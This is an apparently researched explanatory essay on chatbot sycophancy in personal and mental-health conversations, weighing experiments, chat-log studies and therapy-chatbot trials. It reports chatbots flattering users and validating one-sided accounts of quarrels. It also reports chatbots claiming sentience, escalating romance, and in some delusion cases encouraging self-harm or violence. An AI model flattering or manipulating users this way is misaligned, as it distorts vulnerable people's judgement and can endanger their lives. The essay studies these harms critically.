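# Should developers warn users about chatbots, or restrict them, in conversations about relationships and mental health?

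## What is the problem, and what can a developer do about it?

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are programs that answer questions and hold conversations. Their makers sell them for work, study and search, but people also use them to talk about quarrels, break-ups and bad nights. For example, a user may describe an argument with a partner, and the chatbot may agree that the partner is "definitely gaslighting" them, which means manipulating them into doubting their own memory. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) lists this reply among the overconfident verdicts that Claude should avoid. The user's account alone can't show whether the partner is manipulative or just remembers the evening differently.

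The underlying problem is sycophancy, researchers' term for a chatbot's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users more than the facts or the situation warrant. Developers can warn users, restrict them, or change the model (the trained program inside the chatbot) so that it agrees less. People disagree about which of these work and which are appropriate for a company to do.

### Agreement that no fact can expose

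Early research on sycophancy dealt with claims that could be checked, such as a model agreeing with a user who insists that Nice is the capital of France. Social sycophancy concerns the user's actions, views of others or self-image, where there is no fact to check the answer against. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) bases its account on the sociological idea of "face", the self-image that a person wants to keep up in front of others. A model can protect a user's face by praising them or by leaving a doubtful premise unchallenged, as when someone who was nearly hit by a car while longboarding asks how to become more fearless and gets a list of tips.

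An answer can show one form of sycophancy without the other. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, give the example of a user who writes that they think they did something wrong. If the model answers "No, you did not", a test built for factual claims would count the answer as independent because it contradicts the user's stated belief, even though it tells the user what they hoped to hear.

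Because there is no right answer to compare a chatbot's reply with, researchers need a substitute. Cheng, Yu and colleagues used a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether the poster was at fault. One poster had found no bins in a park and left bags of rubbish hanging from a tree. Readers blamed the poster, but OpenAI's GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable". The method has a weakness, because the readers, like the chatbot, hear only the poster's version.

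In *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested for sycophancy without relying on a crowd. They asked each of 17 models the same neutral question 30 times, for instance whether some everyday habit is good or bad, and kept the topics on which the model gave the same verdict at least 80% of the time. Then they opened a fresh conversation in which the user mentioned preferring the opposite but offered no argument. A model that changed its verdict could only be following the user. Depending on the model, this happened in 5% to 56% of cases. Across all models, the rate was 32% on relationship topics and 13% on health topics. The test shows whether a model changes its verdict to match the user's preference, but not whether its first verdict was any good.

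Catching a single sycophantic reply is much harder than measuring how often a chatbot is sycophantic. Given one sycophantic reply and one steady reply, the best detector that Jiang and colleagues trained would pick out the sycophantic one about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Users do no better. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* reports that participants rated sycophantic and non-sycophantic chatbots as equally objective. The wording of the replies may be one reason. When asked about a user who had spent two years pretending to his girlfriend that he was unemployed, a model never said he was right. It wrote that his actions, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a genuine wish to understand the relationship. University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* (2026) describes an experiment with four versions of a chatbot.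 Participants grew sceptical when the chatbot both changed its opinion to match theirs and complimented them, but many found it more authentic when it changed its opinion in a neutral tone.

### How training can reward agreement

After a model has learned to continue text from a very large body of writing and to answer requests by imitating sample answers, people compare pairs of answers, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of the kind they preferred. If they prefer agreement, the model learns to agree, even if nobody intended that. People do seem to prefer it. In the experiments by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, participants rated the sycophantic chatbot's answers about 9% higher in quality. A company that trains its model on customers' approval may therefore be training it to flatter them. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o after public complaints that it flattered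 users.

This explanation is widespread but may be incomplete. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models whose developers had released a copy from every stage of training. The models scored between 41% and 53% on social sycophancy after the first stage, and between 75% and 84% after learning from sample answers. The comparison stage then changed the scores by at most four points, and lowered them in two of the three models. Nobody outside the companies can repeat this test on ChatGPT or Claude, because their intermediate versions are not public. If the same pattern holds for those models, their developers cannot blame sycophancy entirely on users' taste, because the developers chose the sample answers.

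### Who brings personal matters to a chatbot

ChatGPT and Claude are general-purpose chatbots, assistants sold for any task. A companion chatbot, such as Replika or Character.AI, is one that people design or use for a lasting, human-like relationship, though each law defines the category differently. A therapy chatbot is one that its maker designs or markets to treat or support people with mental health problems. These categories overlap, because a general-purpose chatbot can become a companion simply through how someone uses it. Some ChatGPT users experienced the replacement of GPT-4o by a newer model as the loss of a conversation partner, according to a research review summarised in *ШІ-чатботи можуть стати емоційно близькими, але це має ризики*, from the Ukrainian outlet 24tv.ua.

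Anthropic sampled one million Claude conversations from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users. It classed roughly 6% of these as requests for personal guidance, in which people asked what they themselves should do. Relationships made up 12% of those requests, behind health and wellness (27%) and careers (26%). About seven in every thousand conversations were therefore requests for guidance about relationships.

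The share looks about ten times as large for ChatGPT. Faisal (2026), in *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals*, relays a New York Times report on a document that an OpenAI employee gave to the newspaper. According to the document, about 15% of chats seek life advice, and nearly half of these concern relationships and other interpersonal problems. The gap may come partly from Anthropic's narrow definition and partly from differences between the people who use Claude and ChatGPT. OpenAI has not published the document, so it is unclear how the chats were counted. Infobae's *Uno de cada siete chats de ChatGPT pide consejos de vida* (2026) also points out that a share of chats does not show how many people seek such advice.

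Surveys estimate how many people use chatbots for emotional support, and the results depend heavily on the question. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports a February 2026 survey in which one in ten American adults, and one in five of those under 30, said they use chatbots for emotional support. When KFF (2026), a health-policy research organisation, asked about using chatbots for mental health "information or advice" over the past year, 16% said yes.

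In the newest survey of young people, from October 2026, the Jed Foundation, a mental health charity, questioned more than 5,000 Americans aged 9 to 17. Chatterjee (2026), in *Most tweens and teens use AI for schoolwork and emotional support*, reports that 58% use chatbots for schoolwork and a similar share turn to them when sad, stressed, lonely or overwhelmed. A year earlier, Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) found that 12% of 13-to-17-year-olds had used one for emotional support or advice. These figures are weak evidence of a fivefold rise, because the age groups differ and "when stressed" includes uses such as asking ChatGPT about passing a chemistry test, which one 15-year-old told Chatterjee he had done. A study in *JAMA Pediatrics* found that 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had sought mental health advice from a chatbot in 2025, according to KPRC's *Nearly 1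 in 5 US teens and young adults* (2026).

### Why relationships and mental health stand apart

Chatbots can be sycophantic about a quarrel as well as a business plan, but in a quarrel the other person isn't there to object or give their side. Clubic's *Près de 15% des conversations avec ChatGPT portent sur des conseils* reports, from the same leaked document, that OpenAI's own model-behaviour team found ChatGPT starts its analysis before it has enough context and gives firm answers to questions it cannot answer, such as whether a partner's feelings will return. Anthropic's classifier found sycophancy in 25% of relationship conversations, compared with 9% of all guidance conversations.

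The stakes are also high, because people act on what they read. In a separate study of 1.5 million conversations, Anthropic's researchers found that some users had apparently sent messages Claude drafted and then regretted it, although the transcripts cannot confirm that the messages were sent. Many users are also struggling when they ask. In the Jed survey, young people who turned to chatbots in distress reported more loneliness and more past suicidal thoughts than others did. The survey cannot show whether chatbots contributed to this or whether unhappy teenagers seek them out.

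A therapist would ask about the missing half of the story and might notice that a client was getting worse, but often no therapist is available. Anthropic found people telling Claude they had come to it because they could not reach or afford a professional, and in KFF's poll about one in five of those who used AI for health information gave cost or access as a major reason. Nearly two-thirds of the young people in the *JAMA Pediatrics* study had told nobody that they used a chatbot in this way, so no friend or parent could correct a bad answer. When users have no other help, a sycophantic reply is more dangerous, and taking the chatbot away also does more harm.

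### Three harms on different time scales

The quickest harm is distorted judgement after one conversation. Experimenters measure it by perceived rightness (how far participants think their own conduct in a conflict was right) and repair intent (how willing they say they are to apologise, make amends or change). In the live experiment by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, eight rounds of chat with a sycophantic model shifted both. Researchers often report such shifts as an effect size (written *d* or *g*), which is the difference between two groups' averages in units of standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals vary around the average. An effect size of about 0.2 is conventionally considered small. It means that the average person in one group scores higher than about 58% of the other group, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

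Dependence builds up over weeks or months, and can do so even if every answer is sensible. The psychologist Anne Maheux told Chatterjee that in her team's data, middle-school pupils who use chatbots for companionship grow lonelier over time. She suspects that getting help with each passing difficulty weakens the ability to cope with the next one. Her findings are preliminary, and her explanation for the trend is harder to test than the trend itself.

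Acute crisis and delusion affect far fewer people but can be fatal. Researchers at Northeastern University London and King's College London reviewed the literature and described cases of self-harm and users whose paranoid or grandiose beliefs grew stronger as a chatbot kept confirming them. The Russian-language report *Исследование* (2026) also notes dozens of lawsuits against OpenAI, Google and Character.AI, including one over the death of a 14-year-old boy in Florida. Reviews like these collect individual cases, so they can't be used to estimate how often such cases occur.

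These harms need to be considered separately because a remedy for one may do nothing for another. A time limit cannot help someone the first reply has already convinced, and a person deep in a delusion may well read a notice about sycophancy and continue as before.

### Five options

The mildest option is to warn users. An AI disclosure tells them only that they are talking to an AI, while a sycophancy warning tells them that the chatbot may agree with them even when they are wrong. Jiang and colleagues want their detector to alert users when a sycophantic reply appears. Warnings are meant to protect users' judgement, but users remain free to ignore them.

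A usage limit caps or interrupts the time a person spends with the chatbot. It may simply suggest a break after an hour, or it may forcibly end the session. It most directly addresses dependence.

A guardrail is a safeguard that acts inside the conversation. The chatbot might decline to say which partner is to blame, or recognise talk of suicide and refer the user to a person who can help. Guardrails mainly address acute crisis, though one that stops the chatbot from giving a verdict also protects the user's judgement. In September 2026, OpenAI introduced MentalHealthBench, a test of such behaviour. Ámbito's *Cerca del 15 % de los chats de ChatGPT piden consejos* reports that more than 80 psychologists and psychiatrists from 22 countries contributed to the test, which checks, among other things, whether the chatbot asks for enough information and recognises when someone needs professional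 help.

Exclusion means completely barring a group of users, such as minors, or a use, such as therapy. In October 2026 Australia moved towards a ban on emotional intimacy between chatbots and minors, according to Infobae. Such a ban is meant to protect those least able to handle dependence and crisis. It requires age assurance, meaning any method of establishing or estimating a user's age, from checking documents to predicting age from behaviour. Stating a minimum age does little by itself. Most popular chatbots already set one of 13, yet nearly half of American 9-to-12-year-olds have used a chatbot or AI companion, according to a Common Sense Media survey reported in KJZZ's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026).

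Finally, the developer can address the source of distorted judgement by changing the model so that it agrees less. Anthropic trained its newer models on artificial relationship scenarios in which a user pushes back or piles up one-sided detail. This option comes last because it changes the answers everybody gets, including people who never had a problem, and users may never notice that the advice has changed. Someone shut out of a chatbot at least knows what the developer has done, though they would no doubt call exclusion more intrusive.

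## How much harm do agreeable chatbots do in personal conversations?

Each of the five options has some drawback for users, even if it is only the irritation of one more notice, so the case for any of them depends partly on how much harm sycophancy does. Experiments can measure mild effects on people's judgement and relationships. Researchers can't ethically try to cause a delusion or a suicidal crisis, so the evidence on severe harm comes from records of past conversations.

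### How often chatbots take the user's side

Cheng and colleagues published their full results on sycophancy and personal conflict in *Science* in March 2026. They first measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, endorsed something the user had done or was thinking of doing. Replies that took no clear position did not count.

On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, but this figure is most likely a gap in percentage points, not a relative increase. On 2,000 Reddit posts, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases and humans in none, because the team picked posts where Reddit readers had found the poster to be in the wrong. A relative increase can't be calculated from zero. On about 3,000 general requests for advice, humans endorsed the asker's action 39% of the time, and the models' rate was reported as 48% higher. If that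 is also in percentage points, the models endorsed about 87% of the actions, more than twice the human share, and "49% more often" makes the gap sound smaller than it was.

The team also gave the models 6,560 statements about potentially harmful conduct, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document. The models endorsed 47% of these actions. The team had no human rate to compare this with, but endorsing nearly half of them is hard to justify.

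The human answers to the general requests came from top-voted Reddit comments and professional advice columnists, according to an earlier version of the paper by Cheng and colleagues. People who answer strangers in public can be blunt with little risk. Friends might be gentler, in which case chatbots differ less from friends than from these commenters and columnists. The earlier version appeared in October 2025 and already covered 11 models, so the rates describe chatbots that are at least a year old.

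### One conversation about a real quarrel

Frequent agreement does harm only if it changes what people think or do. Cheng and colleagues tested whether it does in three experiments with 2,405 American participants. They preregistered all three, meaning they recorded their hypotheses and planned analysis beforehand.

In the first two experiments, 1,605 participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts posted on Reddit. Reddit readers had blamed the poster in each, but GPT-4o had not. Participants read one reply that either affirmed what they had done or agreed with the Reddit readers. Those who read the affirming reply rated themselves 62% more in the right than the others did in one experiment and 43% more in the other. Their intention to repair the conflict was 28% and 21% lower, respectively. Neither the reply's tone (warm or machine-like) nor whether participants believed a human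 or an AI had written it made a significant difference to either outcome.

The third experiment used real conflicts because people have nothing at stake in imagined ones. The researchers showed 800 people examples of four common kinds of conflict and asked them to recall a similar one from their own lives. They chose ambiguous and fairly minor conflicts, partly so that participants might change their minds and partly to avoid distressing them. Each person then discussed their conflict with a chatbot over eight rounds of live chat. In half of the conditions, the chatbot was set to affirm the user's conduct about as often as leading commercial models do. In the other half, it was set to disapprove. Afterwards, participants rated how right they thought they were and how much they intended to repair the relationship, each on a scale from 1 to 7.

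Perceived rightness was 1.04 points higher after the sycophantic chat, an increase of about 25%. Repair intent was 0.49 points lower, a fall of about 10%. These figures imply that perceived rightness averaged roughly 5.2 after the sycophantic chat and 4.2 in the other group. The points are a better guide than the percentages, which depend on where the scale starts. If the scale had run from 0 to 6 instead of 1 to 7, the same answers would have produced an increase of about a third.

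In a test closer to actual behaviour, participants wrote a letter to the other person in the conflict. In the non-sycophantic groups, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% in the sycophantic groups. The sycophantic replies also mentioned the other person's perspective less often, which may explain part of the effect. After the sycophantic live chat, participants trusted the chatbot more and were about 13% more inclined to return to it with similar questions.

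The term "distorted judgement" goes a little too far for the live experiment. A crowd had judged the user to be at fault in the imagined conflicts, but nobody had judged the real ones. Some participants were presumably in the right, and for them more confidence and less readiness to apologise could be an improvement. The experiment shows that the chatbot's stance influences people whatever the merits of their case, which is worrying enough in a product that takes the user's side by default, but it does not show that people ended up further from the truth.

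### The comparison changes the conclusion

A second difficulty is that the experiment had no neutral baseline, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge. It compared a chatbot that affirmed with one that disapproved, so it can't show how much of the gap of about one point came from each. If people who had talked to no chatbot would have rated their own rightness at 4.7, the affirming chatbot raised the rating by half a point and the disapproving one lowered it by the same amount. If they would have rated it at 5.2, the affirming chatbot changed nothing, and the whole difference came from the disapproving one making people more humble.

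In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one. For the neutral chatbot, they let GPT-4o answer without any instruction about taking sides, then removed any remaining validating language in a second pass. In a preregistered study with 1,099 participants, people who had a single conversation with the sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person more than people who talked to the neutral one, and they were no worse at taking the other person's perspective.

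The null result makes it more plausible that the disapproving chatbot produced some of the gap in the *Science* experiment, but it doesn't show that the harm disappears once the comparison is fair. Ibrahim and colleagues measured blame towards the other person, while Cheng and colleagues measured how people judged themselves, and someone can feel entirely justified without thinking any worse of their partner. Cheng and colleagues also found that people often took "neutral" replies as quiet approval. If that happened in Ibrahim and colleagues' study too, both groups received some validation, and the comparison would understate the effect.

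The right comparison also depends on what a developer is deciding. A developer who might retrain a model needs to know how users fare with more and less agreeable versions. The live experiment provides fairly direct evidence on this, at least if the new version would express disapproval. A developer who might block users from these conversations needs to know how they would fare doing something else, such as ringing a friend, searching the internet or lying awake. Comparisons with the disapproving or neutral chatbot don't measure that.

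### Three weeks of sycophantic advice

Researchers can also learn little about dependence from one conversation, so Ibrahim and colleagues ran a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans. They randomly assigned participants to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one that questioned their views, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations, each at least seven turns long. They chose their topics from 16 prompts about questionable plans or habits, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The team picked these topics because agreement could do harm there, so the trial tested sycophancy under conditions that favour an effect, not in average use.

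At the end of the study, people in the sycophantic group rated their satisfaction with their real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, a small effect (*d* = 0.20). They did not spend less time with other people.

Ibrahim and colleagues think the sycophantic chatbot raised the standard by which people judged their friends and family. Participants in the neutral group felt better understood by the people in their lives than by the chatbot, with a gap of 0.56 points. In the sycophantic group, the gap was 0.13 points. According to the team's statistical model, this smaller gap accounts for 41% of the drop in satisfaction. The team could randomise which chatbot people got but not how understood they felt, so this part of the explanation rests on correlation. People who were disappointed in their friends for some other reason may also have felt less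 understood by them.

The 0.19-point difference in satisfaction survived a correction for making several comparisons, so it is probably not just noise, but it needs a replication. Both groups were fairly satisfied, and the researchers had registered satisfaction as an exploratory measure, not as one of their four main outcomes. Only one of those four clearly changed. Participants still preferred to take personal problems to close friends and family, but in the sycophantic group this preference over the chatbot was 0.37 points weaker than in the neutral group (*d* = 0.19). There was no reliable change in how understood people felt by others, in their willingness to admit that they might be wrong, or in how favourably they compared themselves with other people. The sycophantic group's emotional well-being did not differ from that of the other chatbot groups either.

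The two averages also compare one chatbot with another, so they cannot show that three weeks with a sycophantic chatbot leave people less satisfied than three weeks with no chatbot.

Two shorter studies by the same team make the proposed mechanism more believable. In one, 391 people discussed a personal situation with a chatbot. Those who got the sycophantic version rated it higher for emotional support (*d* = 0.54) and for recognising their strengths (*d* = 0.73), but not for useful information. In the other, 592 people named someone they would normally ask for advice, then talked to a chatbot first. After a sycophantic conversation, they expected to need more effort to make that person understand them (*d* = 0.18) and felt more strongly that they had already talked the matter through enough (*d* = 0.26).

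The second of these effects may matter more than the drop in satisfaction. A person can spend as many hours with friends as before but confide in them less, and a friend who never hears about a quarrel cannot object to the user's version of it. Ibrahim and colleagues did not observe this. Their participants reported what they expected from the next conversation, and hours of social contact don't show whether people have changed what they talk about.

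The effects were no stronger among participants with weaker social ties or more trust in AI, which is evidence against the idea that only lonely or credulous users are at risk. We can't infer from this what happens after a year. The trial's chatbot kept no memory between conversations, while many commercial chatbots now remember what users have told them, which might strengthen the effect. Users may equally get used to praise and stop noticing it.

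### Advice that moved people away from their first leaning

The experiments so far suggest small to moderate harm, with some doubt about the baseline. A large experiment from Carnegie Mellon University seems to suggest the opposite. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave about 1,500 Americans ten decisions each, drawn from 30 settings, such as dividing $3 between themselves and a stranger, investing money for a year, estimating somebody's tax bill, or choosing whether to cooperate with a partner who could betray them.

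For each decision, participants first said which way they were leaning. The researchers then randomly assigned them to no chat, a chat with an ordinary chatbot, or a chat with a version instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning. Participants then made their final choice. To test whether advice drives apart people who start out leaning in opposite directions, the researchers measured "polarization", the average distance between the two camps' choices, in standard deviations.

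The ordinary chatbot was certainly sycophantic. Of the arguments it raised, 62% supported what the user was already inclined to do, and it agreed with and flattered users across all 30 settings. But it brought the two camps closer together. It lowered the choices of people leaning towards the higher option by 0.113 standard deviations and raised the choices of people leaning towards the lower one by 0.103. The change in polarization is the first effect minus the second:

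−0.113 − 0.103 = −0.216

Without a chat, the camps were about 1.03 standard deviations apart, so the sycophantic chatbot closed about a fifth of the gap. It also improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations on questions with a correct answer. Yet 82% of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push people further apart.

Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that even a flattering adviser gives useful information. If 62% of the arguments support the user, the user is less likely to have already thought of the 38% that don't. For instance, someone leaning towards signing up for a lot of dull paid work heard that it could earn them more money, but also that repetitive tasks feel longer than people expect.

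Conlon and Schwardmann's results don't contradict those of Cheng and colleagues on the one comparison that both teams made, between a more and a less sycophantic chatbot. In Conlon and Schwardmann's study, the extra instruction raised the share of supporting arguments to 77% and almost eliminated the moderating effect, so choices were about where they would have been with no chat. The two camps ended up about 0.18 standard deviations further apart than with the ordinary chatbot, with each moving roughly half that distance back towards its initial leaning. Cheng and colleagues likewise found that a more sycophantic chatbot leaves people more convinced of what they were probably inclined to believe. The findings seem to conflict only because Conlon and Schwardmann could also compare a chatbot with no chatbot, a comparison that Cheng and colleagues could not make.

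The subject matter also differs, which limits how far the encouraging results apply to personal conversations. A chatbot can explain a tax schedule or point out a risk in an investment. In a quarrel, it can remind the user that the other person may see things differently, but it cannot supply that person's side. The user's self-image is also much more at stake in a quarrel than in sharing $3 with a stranger.

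Conlon and Schwardmann found that the effect was no different in moral settings than in others, so moral content alone does not seem to reverse it. However, their moral settings involved things like small gifts and carbon offsets, and the chats lasted about three minutes. They warn that the effect may differ in more personal domains, where people's identity or ego is involved.

Their experiment does show that we can't infer, as is common, that people would judge better without a chatbot just because it is sycophantic. We don't yet know whether they would judge their own quarrels better without one. To find out, researchers would need to compare people who discuss their own conflicts with an ordinary chatbot to people who use none.

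Their participants also rated the more sycophantic version slightly less useful and enjoyable than the ordinary one. Cheng and colleagues found the opposite preference, and in another study by Ibrahim and colleagues most people chose the sycophantic chatbot. People may like agreement only up to a point, or they may want more of it about their private lives than about their investments.

### What delusional spirals look like from the inside

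We can learn little from these experiments about the people whom chatbots seem to have harmed most. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) obtained the chat histories of 19 people who had reported psychological harm from a chatbot, or whose families had. Many belonged to a support group for such users, and some had already appeared in the press. The histories contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o.

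A delusional spiral is a long exchange in which a false belief grows as the user and chatbot keep building on it. About half of these users believed they had made a scientific breakthrough, such as faster-than-light travel. Many came to believe that the chatbot was conscious. One tried to found a church and wrote at length as its prophet. Another, convinced that OpenAI was killing sentient AIs, died by suicide while still messaging the chatbot.

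The researchers defined 28 features to look for and used another language model to label every message. On a test sample, its labels matched the majority view of human readers 78% of the time, so the percentages below are approximate. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic. In over a third, the chatbot told users that they or their ideas had great significance, and in about a fifth it presented itself as sentient. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot became far more likely to express it too within the next three messages. Conversations lasted more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages.

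The chatbots handled crises inconsistently. The researchers checked by hand all the messages that the model had marked as suicidal and confirmed 69. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of these cases, but encouraged or assisted self-harm in about 10%. They did worse when users spoke of violence against others, discouraging it in only about 17% of 82 cases. The paper gives two figures for how often they encouraged violence, 17% in one place and one-third in another.

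Case histories like these can show that something happens and in what order. They show, for example, that the chatbots added claims of their own when talking with deluded users. Like the published case reports, they cannot show how often this happens, because the 19 people came forward themselves or through their families, and nobody knows how many others did not. The researchers also left out chat histories that showed no signs of delusion, which is why all 19 contain such signs.

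The evidence on causes is also weak because there is no comparison group of people who used the same chatbots heavily and came to no harm. If GPT-4o was sycophantic in 70% of its messages to everybody, sycophancy alone cannot explain why these particular users came to harm. Causation may also run the other way, since a person already developing a delusion may write for hours and draw increasingly strange replies. Moore and colleagues had no medical records to check this, and they claim only correlations. Families who sue over a death face the same difficulty in proving what would have happened without the chatbot.

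Developers do not need to settle the causal question before acting. If a chatbot encourages someone who is talking about suicide, that reply is a failure whatever caused the person's despair. It is harder to determine whether sycophancy in the thousands of ordinary messages beforehand helped bring the person to that point. Finding out would require following many users over time, including those who stay well.

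### How often chatbots undermine judgement

Estimating how often harm occurs requires a sample of conversations that weren't chosen because they went wrong. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, all from a single week in December 2025, according to The Decoder. This is the Anthropic study in which some users regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted.

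The researchers studied what they call disempowerment. They count a conversation as disempowering if it leaves the user with less accurate beliefs about reality, or leads them to make value judgements that are not really their own or to act against their own values. Changing someone's mind does not count by itself, and neither does helping with a task they could have done themselves. An automated tool rated the conversations so that no researcher had to read them.

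Some of the responses in the study were plainly sycophantic, such as those that emphatically confirmed a user's belief that others were persecuting them. In conversations about relationships, Claude sometimes called a person it had never heard from "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the user what to do about them. Other users repeatedly asked for romantic messages to copy, sometimes more than 100 times in one conversation, and Claude gave them the exact wording and told them how many hours to wait before sending it.

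This last pattern has more to do with doing whatever the user asks than with flattery. A model that agreed less might still write the messages, so the study's figures may include harm that sycophancy didn't cause.

Severe cases were rare. Anthropic calls a case severe when the AI's role has become so extensive that it fundamentally compromises the user's judgement. BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags ‘Disempowerment’ Risks in Real-World AI Chats* puts the rate at 1 in 1,300 conversations for distorted beliefs about reality and 1 in 6,000 for distorted actions. In a sample of 1.5 million, that would be about 1,150 and 250 conversations. The rates were substantially higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, so the overall figures understate the risk in those conversations.

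These numbers could be too high or too low as a measure of harm. They may be too high because they mostly count *potential* harm. Transcripts rarely show what users went on to believe or do, so the researchers rated how far each conversation could have led the user astray. They did find some users who had apparently acted on conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed.

These figures may be too low because the tool assessed each conversation separately. The 19 people in the study by Moore and colleagues had about 250 conversations each, and a belief that grows a little in each conversation might never look severe in any single one.

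The published rates are also per conversation, not per person. Someone who talks to Claude ten times a week has about 520 conversations a year. If each conversation had a 1 in 1,300 risk of being severely reality-distorting, about a third of such users would have at least one within a year. If instead the same few people have most of these conversations, nearly everyone else will never have one. The second possibility seems much more likely, because the problem clusters strongly in certain topics and among vulnerable users, but the published rates don't show how few those people are. OpenAI has published its own estimates for users in mental distress, which also depend on automated labels.

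Sharma and colleagues also found that, among conversations users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a thumbs-up more often than average. A developer who relies on these ratings would therefore tend to miss the problem. Conversations with this potential made up a growing share of the feedback data between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. The researchers do not know why, but Claude, the people who send feedback, or users' trust in AI may have changed.

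All of this evidence on frequency comes from Anthropic's analysis of its own product, Claude, and may not hold for ChatGPT or companion chatbots. Anthropic concedes that AI companies publishing such analyses often address their own questions rather than those of outside researchers. It has since run a pilot in which three outside institutions designed their own studies of Claude conversations.

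## What do people gain from these conversations?

How much someone loses when they lose access to a chatbot depends on how much it helped them and what other help they can get. Many people in distress get very little. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that fewer than half of adults with a mental illness receive any treatment, even in high-income countries. About 23% of people with depression in those countries receive treatment that meets minimum standards, compared with about 8% in poorer countries. Waiting times average more than three months. These figures come from several earlier studies, so they are rough estimates rather than counts for 2026. In the United States, there are about 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy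 Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025).

An estimated 58% of people with clinical-level problems do not seek professional help, and shortages and cost are only part of the reason. Some see no need for treatment, while others want to handle the problem themselves or feel too busy. A chatbot can reach these people because it requires no appointment, but it may also make it easier for them to keep putting off seeing a professional.

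Some users told Claude that they could not reach or afford a professional, and some of them presumably had nowhere else to take a serious question. Anthropic found people asking about medication doses, infant care and credit card debt. It reports that Claude acknowledges its limits in such cases and recommends human guidance, but this recommendation is of little use to people who can't afford that guidance.

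Unmet need shows that people want help, but not that a chatbot provides it. For that we need trials.

### A therapy chatbot with clinicians watching

The best-known evidence of benefit comes from Therabot, a therapy chatbot that a Dartmouth College laboratory has been developing since 2019. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau (2025) tested it on 210 adults with major depression, generalised anxiety disorder or a high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned 106 participants to use the chatbot and 104 to a waiting list. The app prompted users every day for four weeks, then remained available without prompts for another four.

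Symptoms fell by an average of 51% among Therabot users with depression and 31% among those with anxiety. Concerns about weight and body image fell by 19% in the eating-disorder group. All three groups improved significantly more than people on the waiting list at both four and eight weeks. Users spent about six hours with the chatbot on average, and they rated their bond with it about as highly as patients rate their bond with a therapist. Almost three-quarters of the users were receiving no other treatment.

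The percentages overstate what Therabot itself achieved. They compare users with their own earlier state, and people often join a trial when they feel especially bad and then improve anyway. The percentages do not subtract any improvement in the waiting-list group, which did not have the chatbot. A waiting list is also an easy comparison to beat, because the people on it get no attention and know that they are missing out. The trial did not compare Therabot with outpatient therapy, and Heinz and colleagues call for that comparison. Dartmouth nevertheless quotes Nicholas Jacobson, the study's senior author, as calling the results comparable to the best outpatient cognitive therapy.

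We can also learn little about ChatGPT or Claude from these results. The Dartmouth team trained Therabot on material it had developed from established therapeutic practice, and gave it a button for calling emergency services or a crisis line. Staff checked the conversations and stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts. That is about one intervention for every seven users, although the same person may have needed several. Staff also corrected 13 inappropriate replies, some of which gave medical advice. General-purpose chatbots have no clinician on call to step in.

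Heinz told Dartmouth that no generative AI is ready to work fully autonomously in mental health. *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (Psychiatric News, 2025) quotes him and his colleagues as saying that nobody has trained or evaluated existing companion chatbots to treat clinical-level symptoms. The trial shows that a language model can help patients under close supervision, but developers can't cite it as evidence for a product without that supervision.

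Therabot's effect on anxiety may not be typical even of therapy chatbots. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* pooled trials of chatbots that deliver cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice and change unhelpful thought patterns. The chatbots moderately reduced depression across ten studies with 1,301 participants (*d* = −0.40, where negative means fewer symptoms), but had almost no effect on anxiety across eight studies with 1,161 participants (*d* = −0.03).

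*Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) tested *overit*, a chatbot built to help people reinterpret a break-up in a single conversation. The researchers randomly assigned 254 British and American adults to a survey followed by the chat, or to the survey alone. After seven days, distress had fallen considerably more among those who had chatted (*d* = −0.70), and a smaller advantage seemed to remain after a month. The estimate of *d* includes only people who completed the study. Because the comparison group only took the survey, we also can't tell whether writing in a diary or talking to a friend would have worked as well.

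### Less depression, perhaps, but not less loneliness

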